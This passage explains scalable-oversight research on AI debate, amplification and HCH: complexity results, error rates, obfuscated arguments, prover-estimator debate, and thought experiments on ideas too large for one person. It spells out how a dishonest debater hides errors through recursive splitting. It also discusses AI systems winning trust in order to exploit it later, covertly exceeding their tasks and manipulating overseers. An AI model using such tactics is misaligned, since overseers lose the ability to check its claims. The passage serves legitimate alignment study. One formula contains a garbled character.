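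In the version without pointers, people exchange ordinary text of polynomial length. Hubinger first showed that this version reaches PSPACE, and then, in *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020), that it reaches EXP, the problems that a computer can solve in an exponential number of steps. To find out what a program is doing at step i, a person asks what state it was in at step i − 1 and which symbols were near the point it was reading. A person can ask about even a very late step in one line, since 2¹⁰⁰ has only 31 digits. But the tree needs as many levels as the program has steps, whereas the tree for a formula needed only one handover per variable.

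A pointer is a short reference to stored text, which can be any length and can contain other pointers. With pointers, each person can carry out one step of a program, update the stored record and pass the next person a reference to it. This is essentially Turing's relay, and it can solve every problem in R, the class of problems that some program always answers correctly. Irving notes that in the pointer version the judge's work stays within a fixed polynomial, while the experts must do an unlimited amount of work in the background.

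Debate also becomes stronger with cross-examination, in which the judge can question separate copies of a debater that can't confer with each other. Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* (2020) that debate with cross-examination reaches NEXP.

| Arrangement | Class reached | Problems in the class | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying one person | P | Solvable in polynomially many steps | The person can solve anything in P |
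| Debate | PSPACE | Solvable with polynomial memory | Unlimited debaters who play perfectly, and a judge who makes no mistakes |
| HCH without pointers | EXP | Solvable in exponentially many steps | A tree with exponentially many levels, and a model that matches its answers exactly |
| Debate with cross-examination | NEXP | Having a proof, perhaps exponentially long, that someone could check step by step | The assumptions for debate, and copies that can't confer |
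| HCH with pointers | R | Solvable by some program that always finishes | A tree of any depth, and stored text that nobody tampers with |

Hubinger proved only lower bounds, so some of these methods may be able to solve harder problems. But his definition lets H choose a strategy after the problem is fixed. In the proofs about HCH, H already has a program that solves the problem, and the strategy is to simulate it. Christiano's claim is about people who must discover the program. The proofs therefore show that a tree of people can carry out very long computations, but they don't show whether those people would think of the right ones.

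Complexity classes also describe human abilities poorly, because they measure how the work grows as problems get larger, while people have fixed limits. One reader of Hubinger's post remarks that he can solve small logic puzzles from a class that is hard in general, but can't multiply a trillion numbers together, a problem in P. Another objection in the same discussion is that no physical machine is likely to solve all the problems in these classes efficiently, so no trained system will reach the perfect play that the proofs describe. Arguments that a system is honest under perfect play may then not apply to real systems. Hubinger sees the proofs as something like analogies that help compare how powerful the methods are.

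### The arithmetic of error

All of these results assume that each person does their small step correctly. If an answer depends on 1,000 steps that must all be right, and each has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of a correct answer is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000.

Voting helps a great deal. If three people do each step separately and the majority decides, a step goes wrong only when at least two of them make a mistake. The chance of that is

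3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003.

The chance that all 1,000 majorities are right is then about 74%. Five voters per step would raise it to 99%. If errors were always independent, a modest number of extra workers could make a very long chain of reasoning reliable.

Some errors are not independent, because certain questions mislead nearly everyone. Suppose each step has a 0.1% chance of being a question that every voter gets wrong. The chance that none of the 1,000 steps is such a question is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, and adding voters cannot raise the success rate above that. With three voters, who also make some independent mistakes, the success rate is about 27%. The problem is worse in HCH, because the voters are all copies of one person.

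The calculation gives such a pessimistic result because every step has to be right. A single wrong line can invalidate a proof, whereas a conclusion based on twenty separate experiments can still hold if two or three of them turn out to be flawed. Some of the later theorems depend on this difference.

### Obfuscated arguments

Honest mistakes occur more or less at random, but a dishonest expert can make an error hard to find. Barnes and Christiano found this to be a serious problem when they had people debate physics questions in front of judges who knew less physics. The debater defending the wrong answer could often build a long argument that both debaters knew contained an error, though neither could locate it. They called this an obfuscated argument.

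They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. Fast tests can show that such a number is not prime without finding its factors. A number that is not prime must have a factor no larger than its square root, so a dishonest debater who claims that RSA-2048 is prime can split the range up to its square root into two parts and assert that neither contains a factor. The honest debater knows that one of these assertions is false but can't tell which without knowing roughly where the factor is. If the dishonest debater keeps halving the ranges, after 20 rounds there are about a million, and only one contains the factor. A judge who inspects one at random will almost certainly find nothing wrong.

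The same thing can be done in pure logic, where "P implies Q" is false only if P is true and Q is false. To defend a false claim F, the debater picks some claim A that is as likely to be true as false, and makes two assertions:

1. A is true.
2. A implies F.

Exactly one of the two assertions is false, the second if A is true and the first if A is false, so someone who doesn't know whether A is true can only guess which. The debater then picks another uncertain claim, B, and defends the first assertion by saying that B implies A, and that "B implies A" implies A. The debater defends the second assertion in the same way, using a third uncertain claim. There are now four assertions, exactly one of which is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. Every further round halves the chance that any particular assertion is false.

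Barnes and Christiano don't think the RSA example would defeat a sensible judge, because the honest argument, a proof that the test for primes works, looks quite different from a million unchecked ranges. They were more worried about the physics debates, where honest arguments were also long and depended on many separate claims. Two honest arguments they wrote out had about 30 parts each when less than half finished. To favour the honest side, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single part, which they considered unreasonable. An honest debater says that the argument is sound although the judge can't check all of it, and a dishonest opponent replies that it must contain a mistake somewhere. The judge hears much the same exchange when the dishonest debater makes the argument and the honest one objects.

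An obvious response is to make the dishonest debater explain why the error would be easy to find if it existed. Such an explanation often depends on experience that the honest debater can't put into words, such as a physicist's sense, from solving many problems, that one approach will be messy. Experts are justifiably confident about many more things than they can prove step by step to a layperson.

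For debaters with realistic computing power, this lowers the theoretical limit from PSPACE to a class called MA. A problem is in MA if someone could write out a complete argument of polynomial length that a judge could verify, perhaps using random checks. Such debaters can therefore establish little through debate that they couldn't write down in full.

Amplification has an equivalent problem. A person may divide a question into subquestions that the assistant can't answer, and the assistant's guesses may look like knowledge. Barnes and Christiano say that one can't always tell a good division from a bad one without unpacking the whole tree. The difficulty is the amount of work this takes. Obfuscated arguments don't show that there are answers HCH couldn't find, because its endless tree would contain a person at every leaf, including the one with the error. They do give reason to doubt that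 distillation would let people benefit from an enormous tree while checking only a little of it.

### Writing out the whole argument

One reply is to forbid the debaters from leaving out details. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) requires Alice to write down every step of her reasoning, with each step small enough for a person to judge. Bob can check every step himself, so Alice cannot hide an error from him. He points to a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge looks only at that step.

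The method is called doubly efficient because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. If the argument has T steps, the honest debater needs roughly T × log T steps of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays the same however large T is. Under the PSPACE theorem, by contrast, the honest debater may need exponentially more computation than it could ever have.

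People don't all give the same answer to a question, so Brown-Cohen and Irving's team also proved a version of their result in which human judgments are random. Suppose an AI system reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and Alice leaves out a study because of its flawed methods. She has to predict what share of human raters, say three quarters, would agree that the study has a clear flaw. If Bob disputes this step, the judge asks a sample of raters. Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to her prediction.

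This version works only if the final answer is not too sensitive to small changes in human judgment. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number K. If the probability of each human answer changes by at most δ, the probability of the final answer must change by less than K × δ. In the worst case K is about as large as T, so 1,000 shifts of a tenth of a percentage point could completely change the result. The number of human judgments grows with K², so the method saves work only if K is much smaller than the square root of T.

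A constant number of human answers can also be large. In the published protocol, the judge takes 192 × d² × log 100 samples, where d is 150 × K rounded up. Even for K = 1, that is about 20 million human answers for a single disputed step. Proofs of this kind often use far larger constants than necessary, and the team's computer-checked version uses different ones. The theorem describes how the work grows and gives little guidance on how much work a real debate would take.

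The theorems also make the demanding assumptions that debaters can predict human judgments accurately and that those judgments define what counts as correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the method can be extended to judges who are reliably wrong about some questions, an error that voting can't fix either.

Above all, there must be a complete argument of manageable length, in steps that people can judge. An AI system may instead have learned a rule of thumb from a vast amount of data. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers a rule that the system can apply in a few steps, but whose justification in human terms would be about as long as all the system's training data. Writing out the whole justification is infeasible, and letting Alice show only the parts that Bob asks about would bring back the problem of obfuscated arguments.

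The same post describes a way to catch a debater who pretends to know things. If Alice claims to know that none of a million ranges contains a factor, Bob can multiply two primes of his own and ask a fresh copy of Alice to factor the result. If she fails, he has evidence that she couldn't have known the original answer. This works for factoring because anyone can make a hard problem whose answer they already know. It fails for some other problems. One example is a problem based on cryptographic functions designed to be impossible to reverse, for which nobody knows how to make a convincing test question together with its answer.

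### Giving probabilities instead of finding the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes Bob's job from finding the error to estimating probabilities. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, states how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim where she thinks his estimate is wrong and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues with that subclaim, and at the end a human judge settles a question small enough to answer directly. At the start, Alice earns points according to the probability Bob gives her overall answer. After that, she gains points only when she correctly identifies the direction of his errors.

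Suppose Alice divides a false claim into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she does the same with that subclaim, his next estimate is off by about 0.01. Alice gains almost nothing from these rounds because she can't point to a specific mistake in Bob's estimates. In an ordinary debate, Bob would have lost for failing to find the flaw.

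The main theorem has two parts. The part about honest provers assumes that Alice can answer every subquestion in her argument and that the argument is stable, with a number ρ measuring its stability. This means that if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong. In a debate of d rounds, Alice's expected score is then at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, whatever Bob does.

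For dishonest provers, the theorem requires neither assumption. For any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob with only moderately more computing power who keeps her average score down to at most

(share of questions she answers correctly) × 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,

where η is a margin that Bob can make as small as he likes by doing more work. The first term comes from the points that Alice earns at the start. Alice therefore can't earn much by giving wrong answers, even with obfuscated arguments.

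Brown-Cohen and colleagues give an example of a stable argument. Suppose that two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. The majority would change only if at least a quarter of the favourable studies were wrong. If each of these has a 5% chance of being wrong, the majority has at most a 20% chance of being wrong, even if the errors tend to occur together. This argument has ρ = 4. An argument with 1,000 parts that fails if any one part is wrong has ρ = 1,000.

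Correct but unstable arguments lose under these rules because the method can't distinguish them from obfuscated ones. Alice needs only one stable argument for her answer, but for some questions she may have none. Mathematical proofs are a problem because every line usually matters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking the mathematical parts by computer and keeping debate for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

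Three things limit the theorem's practical use. Bob's work grows with 2³𐞥, where q is the number of subclaims in each round, so ten subclaims multiply his work by about a billion. The proof also shows only that a suitable Bob exists. It constructs him by repeatedly correcting his estimates towards the true answers. Nobody would have those answers in a real debate, so developers would have to hope that training finds him in some other way. Finally, the guarantee holds on average across many questions, so the judge can't use it to determine who is right in a particular debate.

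The July 2026 revision of the paper corrects an error in an earlier version of this theorem. It defines stability differently, using the chance that each subclaim is wrong when considered by itself.

### Fewer checks and a single expert

Two papers from 2026 look at how little a judge needs to see. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits a judge has to read, where a bit is a single yes or no. Suppose a computation consists of about a billion simple logical operations. One debater, Alice, writes down the result of every operation, and the other, Bob, gives the location of an alleged mistake. The judge reads 30 bits for the location and three more to check that operation. Doubling the length of the computation adds only one bit.

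One proof shows that, for any problem debate can efficiently decide, the amount the judge must check grows no faster than roughly the logarithm of the question's length. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge makes no mistakes. A debater can point the judge to an error only if he can find it, so the result doesn't address obfuscated arguments, which contain errors that the debaters can't locate.

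*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) asks whether the second expert is necessary. Debate works only if the two experts are about equally able and one of them argues for the truth. A theorem from around 1990 shows that a single untrusted expert can convince a limited judge of the answer to any PSPACE problem. But its proof turns the whole problem into algebra, which is impossible if some steps consist of asking a person for a judgment. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that no single-expert method can work for every computation that includes such steps. If the answer depends on every human judgment being right, the judge has to check them all.

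Chen and colleagues found two exceptions. In the first, the human judgments follow a simple algebraic pattern, and the judge needs to check only one judgment. A database can follow such a pattern, but there is little reason to expect that real human judgments do. The second, more relevant exception is a computation whose result stays the same even if a small fraction of the judgments are wrong.

Random checks are then enough, at least in the simplest case. Suppose the result is correct as long as no more than 1% of the judgments are wrong. If more than 1% of the expert's reports are false, 300 random checks will find at least one false report about 95% of the time. Most of the paper deals with cases where one judgment determines the next question, since an expert could then lie about the questions as well as the answers.

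Chen and colleagues argue that because people make mistakes, any sensible procedure based on human judgment should be robust in this way. They say developers could often achieve this by rephrasing questions or asking several people. Asking several people doesn't help with questions that mislead everyone, but a robust computation can tolerate those too. If one judgment in 1,000 misleads everyone, a result that survives errors in 1% of judgments is still safe, whereas a chain of 1,000 necessary steps succeeds at most 37% of the time. This assumes that misleading questions stay rare, but an expert who can choose which argument to present could look for one that contains many of them.

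## Thought experiments about ideas too large for one person

The theorems about trees and debates assume that a problem can be broken into steps a person can judge, but some important ideas may not break down this way. Nobody can hire a billion people for a day each to test this, so critics and defenders of amplification have argued from imagined cases.

### A textbook by people who last one day

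One of Christiano's test cases is a group of people who are each around for only one day and have never learned calculus. Together they must write a good textbook on general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. Each person starts fresh, reads some of what earlier people wrote, and adds to it. The group can include any number of people.

The case for failure has three premises:

1. Only someone who understands general relativity can write a good book about it.
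2. Understanding it takes calculus and then the geometry of curved spaces, which together take much longer than a day to learn.
3. Nobody in the group has longer than a day.

The third premise is part of the set-up, so a defender has to dispute one of the others. One argument against the second is that the group could spend thousands of days improving its explanations, until a newcomer can learn in an hour what used to take a month. But physics students also spend years on exercises, and better explanations can't replace all of that practice.

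The first premise looks weaker. Someone could write the chapter on planetary orbits from a list of rules and solved examples without knowing where the rules came from. Seeing what the theory should be is harder. Einstein began with the thought that a falling person doesn't feel their own weight, and eight years later he had equations in which matter curves space and time. Someone has to suspect that those two ideas are connected, which requires some grasp of both.

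Progress therefore depends largely on how long each person takes to catch up. If every new layer of the theory adds ten minutes of reading, then after 48 layers reading fills an eight-hour day and progress stops. If each layer also lets people replace older notes with a shorter summary, the reading time can stay constant. Nobody knows how far general relativity can be compressed this way. The example shows that unlimited total time makes up for the limit on each person's time only if people can pass on their understanding through notes.

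In *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, Christiano described an easier task. Two quantum physicists disagree about the result of an accelerator experiment, and the judge is a smart person who is experienced at judging debates but knows no calculus. The judge only has to recognise the better answer, but will never have a reasonable picture of quantum mechanics. Christiano could imagine this working and called it "an incredibly intimidating prospect". He added that society has few good examples of debate bridging very large gaps in expertise, although most real debates take place under poor conditions.

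Christiano hopes that judges can build up from weak guesses. A judge's first guess is right more often than chance on easy questions. A short debate that ends in such a guess should do a little better, and a long debate that ends in a short debate should do better again. He worries about consistent errors on one kind of question, but not about random errors, even at a rate of 40%.

### Yudkowsky's challenge

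Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who thinks aligning advanced AI is extremely hard, based an objection on the one-day limit. His *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (2018) was published with Christiano's replies between the paragraphs. Yudkowsky imagines copies of someone who knows only arithmetic but is clever enough to understand algebra by the end of the day, and asks how a system of such copies could invent Hessian-free optimization.

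This method trains neural networks using both the slope of the error and how that slope changes. For a network with a million adjustable numbers, a full table of those changes would have a million million entries. The method uses this information without writing out the table. Yudkowsky chose this example because he couldn't think of an everyday metaphor that would let someone without calculus use the method in an engineering design. He thought that even if such a metaphor existed, that person would be very unlikely to come up with it.

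The copies aren't allowed to simply run an intelligent program by hand, because that would be Turing's relay again and they would understand nothing. Yudkowsky compares such a group to John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man who can't read Chinese produces sensible replies by following written rules for handling the characters. He might order dinner in Chinese this way, but he can't choose the dish he likes. Yudkowsky argues that a group of decent people likewise can't make sure an invention serves good ends if none of them understands it, because their good intentions apply only to what they understand.

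Christiano replied that he had never relied on a system inheriting good intentions from its parts. He thinks systems go wrong because a specific process inside them optimizes for the wrong thing. He wants to start with weak assistants that contain no such process and combine them without adding one. Yudkowsky pointed out that a large enough group might create such a process by accident, for instance by letting proposals compete for the members' approval until the most manipulative one won. Christiano agreed that this would put them "back to square one". He has also accepted that good sense alone won't be enough to prevent this, and that people will need to understand, to some extent, which kinds of optimization are dangerous.

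Christiano accepted that amplification can't make a person more capable than they would be if they could think for as long as they like. He expects that even people with very little time each would eventually converge on good enough answers. Yudkowsky's counterexample is a neural network that plays Go, whose choice of move improves for a while as it runs longer and then stops improving. A second network could learn to jump straight to the state the first one reaches after 100 passes, and could then run for 200 more. It would reach the same plateau sooner, but the system would get no outside signal that better moves exist.

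Yudkowsky believed that a civilization of long-lived copies of Christiano could do good things. He objected to limiting each copy to one day, which Christiano had done because developers couldn't collect enough training examples if each took a month of someone's time. Yudkowsky was not sure that people with an IQ of 90 who lived for one day each would ever invent fire or the wheel.

The challenge leaves out the possibility of partial understanding. Many scientists use statistical tests they couldn't derive, but they know what the tests are for and can often tell when one has gone wrong. A good summary might give members of a group this kind of understanding of Hessian-free optimization. Yudkowsky's argument is strong against the idea that good members automatically make a good group. His doubt that a group could invent the technique rests on an intuition that Christiano didn't share. Christiano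 suggested finding simple tasks on which they disagreed and running the experiment, and Ought soon tried something similar with relays of programmers.

They also disagreed about distillation. Yudkowsky said that an exact imitation of a trustworthy person would be trustworthy, but an approximate one might do more than it was asked. For example, a program could solve Rubik's Cubes and also use the computer's memory chips to send mobile-phone signals. Imitating someone exactly is also harder than outperforming them. It would be easier to beat the Go master Shusaku than to play games that a scholar couldn't tell from his. Christiano agreed that he couldn't count on perfect imitation. He hoped that a smarter overseer with some view of the system's workings would notice the hidden signal. But amplification is supposed to provide that overseer, so a limit on amplification would undermine this answer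 too.

### Ramanujan's flash of insight

Some ideas seem out of reach even for someone with plenty of time. The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan recorded nearly 3,900 results, and he couldn't describe the steps that led him to many of them. In *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, Alex Zhu asks whether HCH, the endless tree of people consulting copies of themselves, could match a theorem-proving program that reasoned as Ramanujan did.

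Zhu quotes a well-known story about a puzzle that Ramanujan solved. The houses on a street carry the numbers 1 to n, and one house stands where all the lower numbers add up to the same total as all the higher ones. The street has at least 50 houses and no more than 500, and the solver has to find both n and the number of that house. Ramanujan gave a continued fraction (a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction, and so on) that solved the puzzle for streets of every length. He said he knew at once that the answer was a continued fraction, asked himself which one, and "the answer came to my mind".

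Ordinary algebra can retrace the result. If the house is number x, the two sides balance when n(n + 1)/2 = x². Multiplying by 8 and adding 1 gives

(2n + 1)² − 2(2x)² = 1.

So (2n + 1)/(2x) is very close to the square root of 2. The continued fraction for that root gives the approximations 3/2, 7/5, 17/12, 41/29, 99/70, 239/169 and 577/408, and every other one, starting with 3/2, fits the equation. From 17/12 we get house 6 on a street of 8, and from 577/408 we get house 204 on a street of 288, which is the only answer in the range.

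Zhu accepts that people can verify results like this step by step, as mathematicians have done for most of Ramanujan's claims. He doubts that explicit steps could have produced them, and says he knows of no later mathematician who has worked in the same style. The puzzle is weak support for this doubt, because a team could test all 451 possible streets and would have reason to look for a pattern in the lengths that work (1, 8, 49, 288). Zhu's doubt is more convincing for the results that opened new areas of mathematics, where nobody had a list of cases to try.

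A reader of Zhu's post answers that we shouldn't imagine Ramanujan's thinking as wholly different from that of other great mathematicians. The reader argues that anyone who could imitate winners of the Fields Medal, a top honour in mathematics, could probably imitate him too. That may be true, but nobody has shown that a tree of people could imitate a Fields medallist.

Another reader suggests that HCH could take the theorem-prover apart, learn how it works and then reason the same way. But Christiano wanted HCH to need only a modest multiple of the program's own resources, and working out why a complicated program succeeds could take vastly more than running it. A more cautious team could reject every program it couldn't understand with the resources it had, though it would then lose the benefit of a mechanical Ramanujan.

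Christiano's answer is that a team may use an intuition simply because it works. If the program's theorems have held up whenever anyone checked them, that record is a reason to believe the next one. This reasoning runs into difficulty when the same intuition suggests things nobody can check, because the record is equally consistent with the program always being right and with its being right only when someone can check. The second explanation is a serious possibility if the program is telling the truth to gain trust that it will later exploit.

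### The hidden steps in ordinary thinking

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, made a more general version of the Ramanujan objection on a podcast. He said that factored cognition seems to need "magic flashes of intuition" that don't divide into parts. Rafael Harth replies in *Intuition* that such flashes are not a special kind of thinking. A mathematician might feel sure that a conjecture is true and find a short proof two minutes later. She will then cite the proof and stop calling her belief an intuition, even though how she first came to it hasn't changed. Harth concludes that people call a result intuition when they can't explain it afterwards.

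This makes the problem larger, because it means nearly all thinking consists of hidden steps. Harth uses the word "primitive" for a task that the brain completes through such steps. Most people have a primitive for predicting where a ball will land, and a chess professional has many for judging positions. A tree of people can't divide a primitive, so it must either use those its members already have or help them develop new ones. New ones usually come from talent and perhaps thousands of hours of experience, and each worker has only one day. Copying an expert gives the tree a better start, but the tree can't add much to the abilities the expert already has.

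A chain of smaller primitives can sometimes replace a large one, although the argument assumes otherwise. A person who can't see the answer to 12 × 17 at once can work out 10 × 17 and 2 × 17 and add the results. It is much less clear whether such a chain could replace a chess professional's feel for a position.

Harth went on to ask what someone in the tree lacks that a person thinking alone for a hundred years would have. Both divide problems into parts. But the lone thinker can switch between asking and answering millions of times, and each answer helps with choosing the next question. Harth models this by supposing that each answer increases the thinker's understanding by a fraction c of what it already is. After t questions, understanding has grown by a factor of

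(1 + c)ᵗ.

Suppose a person in the tree has time for 20 questions, and each good answer increases their understanding by 10%. Their understanding ends up 6.7 times as great. A lone thinker who answers each question hastily might gain only 0.01% per question. That thinker catches up after about 19,000 questions, which takes little more than a day at five seconds each, and then continues to improve.

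Harth concluded that HCH would probably not be superintelligent. He gave an 85% chance that Ought would fail to show people solving the hardest exercise in an unfamiliar textbook by working half an hour each. But in his model, good notes could let a chain of people keep building understanding, provided each newcomer recovers more than about 15% of the previous person's understanding and still has time for 20 questions. If catching up takes longer the more there is to know, progress stops when a newcomer spends the whole session reading, as would happen with the relativity textbook.

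### Choosing where to divide

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that the hard part is finding the right way to divide the work. He accepts that assembly lines and competitive markets divide some kinds of work very well. He points out that a hundred people can trivially match one person's month of work by letting one of them do it alone, so the question is whether they can match it when each does only a small piece.

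Harth imagines a 900,000-line program divided well into three parts, connected by short descriptions of what each part expects from the others. Each team's job is only slightly harder than writing a separate 300,000-line program. If the boundaries are in the wrong places, every team has to understand much of what the other two are doing. Someone has to know a good deal about the program to choose the right boundaries.

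Amplification has to find such boundaries repeatedly, because it divides the problem into pieces, then divides those pieces, and so on. Wentworth argues that a single piece people can't divide is enough to ruin the result. That claim is too strong if people can reach the answer another way, or if the piece is small enough for one person to handle. But the objection is serious when everything depends on one large idea, as general relativity does.

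The person at the top could ask the tree how to divide the problem. Harth doubts this would help much, because good questions tend to emerge from the answers to earlier ones. Someone forecasting whether China or the United States will lead in advanced AI may have to explore the subject for some time before realising they should ask what share of each country's AI effort goes towards general intelligence. Finding the ideal questions in advance could be about as hard as solving the problem.

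People do make progress with imperfect divisions, however. Scott Garrabrant wanted a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or disproved. He listed the properties the method should have, built systems with one property each, then systems with several, and finally found a method, called logical induction, that had them all. The finished method has no separate parts corresponding to those properties. The early systems helped because he learned from them, even though he couldn't combine them. A tree can copy this approach only if it can pass on what somebody learned from a failed attempt as well as the result.

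Wentworth also worries that persuasive messages could spread through a very large tree even if they are false. Some worker may ignore the task and reply that the person at the top urgently needs to know something. If the message is persuasive, others will pass it up whether or not it is true, and the messages that reach the top will be the most persuasive of an enormous number. Wei Dai, who has long written about Christiano's proposals, objected that economists trace most of the inefficiency of organisations to conflicting interests, which copies of one person wouldn't have. Wentworth replied that even groups with a shared goal struggle to work out whose contribution was valuable. His worry about persuasive messages doesn't depend on conflicting interests either, because a worker can pass on a false message in good faith.

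### A method nobody can explain

People could at least recognise a good textbook or a correct theorem once they had it, but Christiano also considered cases where an AI gives good advice for reasons nobody can follow. In the 80,000 Hours interview, an AI recommends a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with an argument that makes no sense to its supervisors. They can approve the design and see what happens, or reject it and permanently give up a large class of useful things the AI could do.

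*Towards formalizing universality* works through an example of such "alien reasoning". A computer searches for a program that predicts well and finds one that forecasts whether the stock market will rise today. The program fills in a square table of numbers. Row i and column i stand for the same statement, and statement 0 is "the market will rise today". The entry in row i and column j represents the chance that statements i and j are both true, so the entry in row 0 and column 0 is the forecast.

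The program contains only rules that the chances in a table must obey, with no record of what the rows mean. For example, if statements i and j together imply statement k, the chance of i and j can't be greater than the chance of i and k. Among the tables that obey the rules, the program picks the one with the largest determinant, a single number calculated from the entries.

A table with two statements shows how this can give sensible answers. Let p be the chance that the market will rise, and suppose the other statement is already known to be true. The chance that both are true is also p, so the first row is (p, p) and the second is (p, 1). The determinant is p × 1 − p × p, or p − p², which is largest when p is one half, so with no information about the market, the program forecasts 50%.

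With thousands of statements, nobody could see why the forecasts come out as they do. Christiano chose a method for which mathematicians could give some justification, but he says finding the justification might be much harder than finding the program. Other successful methods may have no clear justification. He therefore wants overseers to be able to learn from a method's success, as a careful Bayesian would. A Bayesian starts by giving simpler explanations a higher probability, then adjusts the probabilities based on how well each explanation fits the evidence.

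The forecasts are easy to assess, because anyone can keep a record of how often they are right. The thousands of other entries are harder, because someone has to find out what the rows stand for. Suppose an overseer has found a promising way to read them. Christiano compares two explanations of the program's success:

- If you read the table this way and choose the largest determinant, the forecasts happen to be good.
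- When you describe the real world in this way, its table tends to have a large determinant.

The second explanation accounts for both the rules the table obeys and the good forecasts with a single fact. It also gives the overseer a reason to trust the other entries. If the second explanation takes ten fewer bits to state than the first, and the Bayesian halves an explanation's starting probability for each extra bit, the second starts out 1,024 times as probable.

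So an overseer could have good grounds for trusting a method without an argument for why it works. But both explanations fit the past forecasts equally well, so the choice between them depends entirely on which is simpler. The Bayesian in the example is also an ideal reasoner who can consider every possible reading of the table, whereas a tree of people would have to find the right one. Christiano can only hope that this is not much harder than finding the program. He calls the discussion speculative. He worries more about opaque methods that "just work" than about an AI that designs another AI, because a team that knew everything the first AI knew would also know its reasons for trusting the second.

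### The price of small questions

Even if a team could learn to trust alien methods, an AI could still manipulate the team's members with a message. To guard against this, Christiano proposes breaking questions into very small pieces. He calls this security amplification because the group should be harder to manipulate than any one member.

He measures the complexity of a question Q as

k(Q) = −log₂ µ(Q),

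where µ(Q) is the chance that Q would come up if a well-meaning person produced questions at random in many different ways. A question with a chance of one in eight has a complexity of 3 bits. Half of the time, this person thinks of a question and then picks one of the subquestions that would arise in answering it. That makes a subquestion fairly likely to come up if it could have arisen from many different questions.

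Suppose people divide each question into 16 parts. Christiano shows that a part is simpler than the whole question if someone who saw only that part would have at most a 1 in 32 chance of guessing the whole. For example, a worker asked when an event happened can't tell whether the person asking wants to know if it caused the Great Depression or resulted from the Spanish flu.

On this account, the worker is safe because they don't know what the question is for. But the same ignorance led Zhu's imaginary assistants to count every YouTube view three times. A worker who knows more about the question's purpose is better able to notice that an answer would be useless or harmful, but is also easier to target.

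Christiano guessed how much a careful person could safely read. He felt fairly confident that 100 million random questions would not include an attack, but he would not rely on this for 10³⁰ questions. Ten people who each wrote a question every 30 seconds would produce about two million in a working year. If they concentrated on suspicious questions and found attacks 50 times as often as by chance, they could test the lower figure in that year. In bits, the two figures are about 27 and 100. Ordinary English carries roughly one bit per letter, so 27 bits is a question of about five words. Christiano was sure his measure of complexity was not quite right, but the calculation gives an idea of how narrow the safe range might be.

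Many skills don't fit in that range. An experienced physicist may sense that a page of calculation has gone wrong but be unable to tell from any single line. A reader of *Towards formalizing universality* asked Christiano why anyone should trust a judgment made without such knowledge. He replied with the example of an AI that someone ignorant of chemistry would expect to be safe. The AI might cause a chemical disaster that any chemist would have foreseen, but he thought that even a chemist should be fairly reassured overall. That seems right if the gaps in the team's knowledge are unrelated to what the AI does, but the judgment is less reassuring if training rewards the AI for whatever the team fails to notice.

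### Universal explainers and closed minds

Philosophers had argued about the limits of human understanding long before anyone proposed amplification. David Deutsch holds that people are universal explainers, limited only by speed and memory. Colin McGinn argued in 1989 that every kind of mind may be closed to some truths because it can't form the concepts they require. A monkey can't form the concept of an electron, however long it lives. McGinn thought that humans are likewise unable to form the concept of whatever connects the brain to consciousness, although he considered the link perfectly natural. Introspection shows us only experience and examining the brain shows us only tissue, so neither shows us how the two are connected.

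*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* takes a position close to Deutsch's. It says everything in the world can be described mathematically, and people can model any mathematical object. When a system has too many parts to keep in mind, people group the parts into larger units, so that a series of chess moves becomes a strategy and a mass of traders becomes a market. Any remaining limits are those of working memory, which pen and paper can extend. Grouping works only if the parts can be grouped well. A market has useful regularities at a large scale, but a neural network might succeed because of millions of small regularities that don't add up to anything simpler.

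If McGinn is right about some subject, amplification won't help with it, however the copies are organised, because copies of a person all form concepts in the same way, and so does one person with unlimited time. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected to the comparison with monkeys, because monkeys can't even understand a question about electrons, while humans can ask how the brain produces consciousness. If being able to ask a question is a sign that one could understand the answer, people may be able to understand the answer to every question they can put into words. A supervisor would still have to worry about questions that nobody thinks to ask.

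The relativity textbook can't settle this dispute. Physicists already understand general relativity, so if the one-day writers failed, the cause would be the time limit. Ramanujan was human, so his insights can't show that anything is closed to humans in general. The alien reasoning example comes closest to a test. Christiano's Bayesian has to match the rows of the program's table to features of the world, and McGinn's view implies that some rows might stand for features that humans can't conceive of. People could still check the program's stock market forecasts, but they could never find out what those rows represented.

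## Ought's experiments on dividing a task among people

In 2018, AI systems were not good enough at answering open-ended questions to serve as the assistants in Christiano's scheme, so the research group Ought used people instead. Andreas Stuhlmüller, a former researcher at Stanford's Computation and Cognition lab, had founded Ought to find ways of using machine learning to help people think. He wanted to know whether thinking could be divided into small pieces before trying to automate those pieces.

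Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $525,000 to Ought in May 2018, partly because it trusted Christiano's judgment of the project (*Ought — General Support (2018)*). It recommended another $1 million in 2019 and about $1.6 million in 2020. Christiano also donated to Ought and sat on its board, so the people testing his claim mostly hoped it was true, though they reported their failures frankly.

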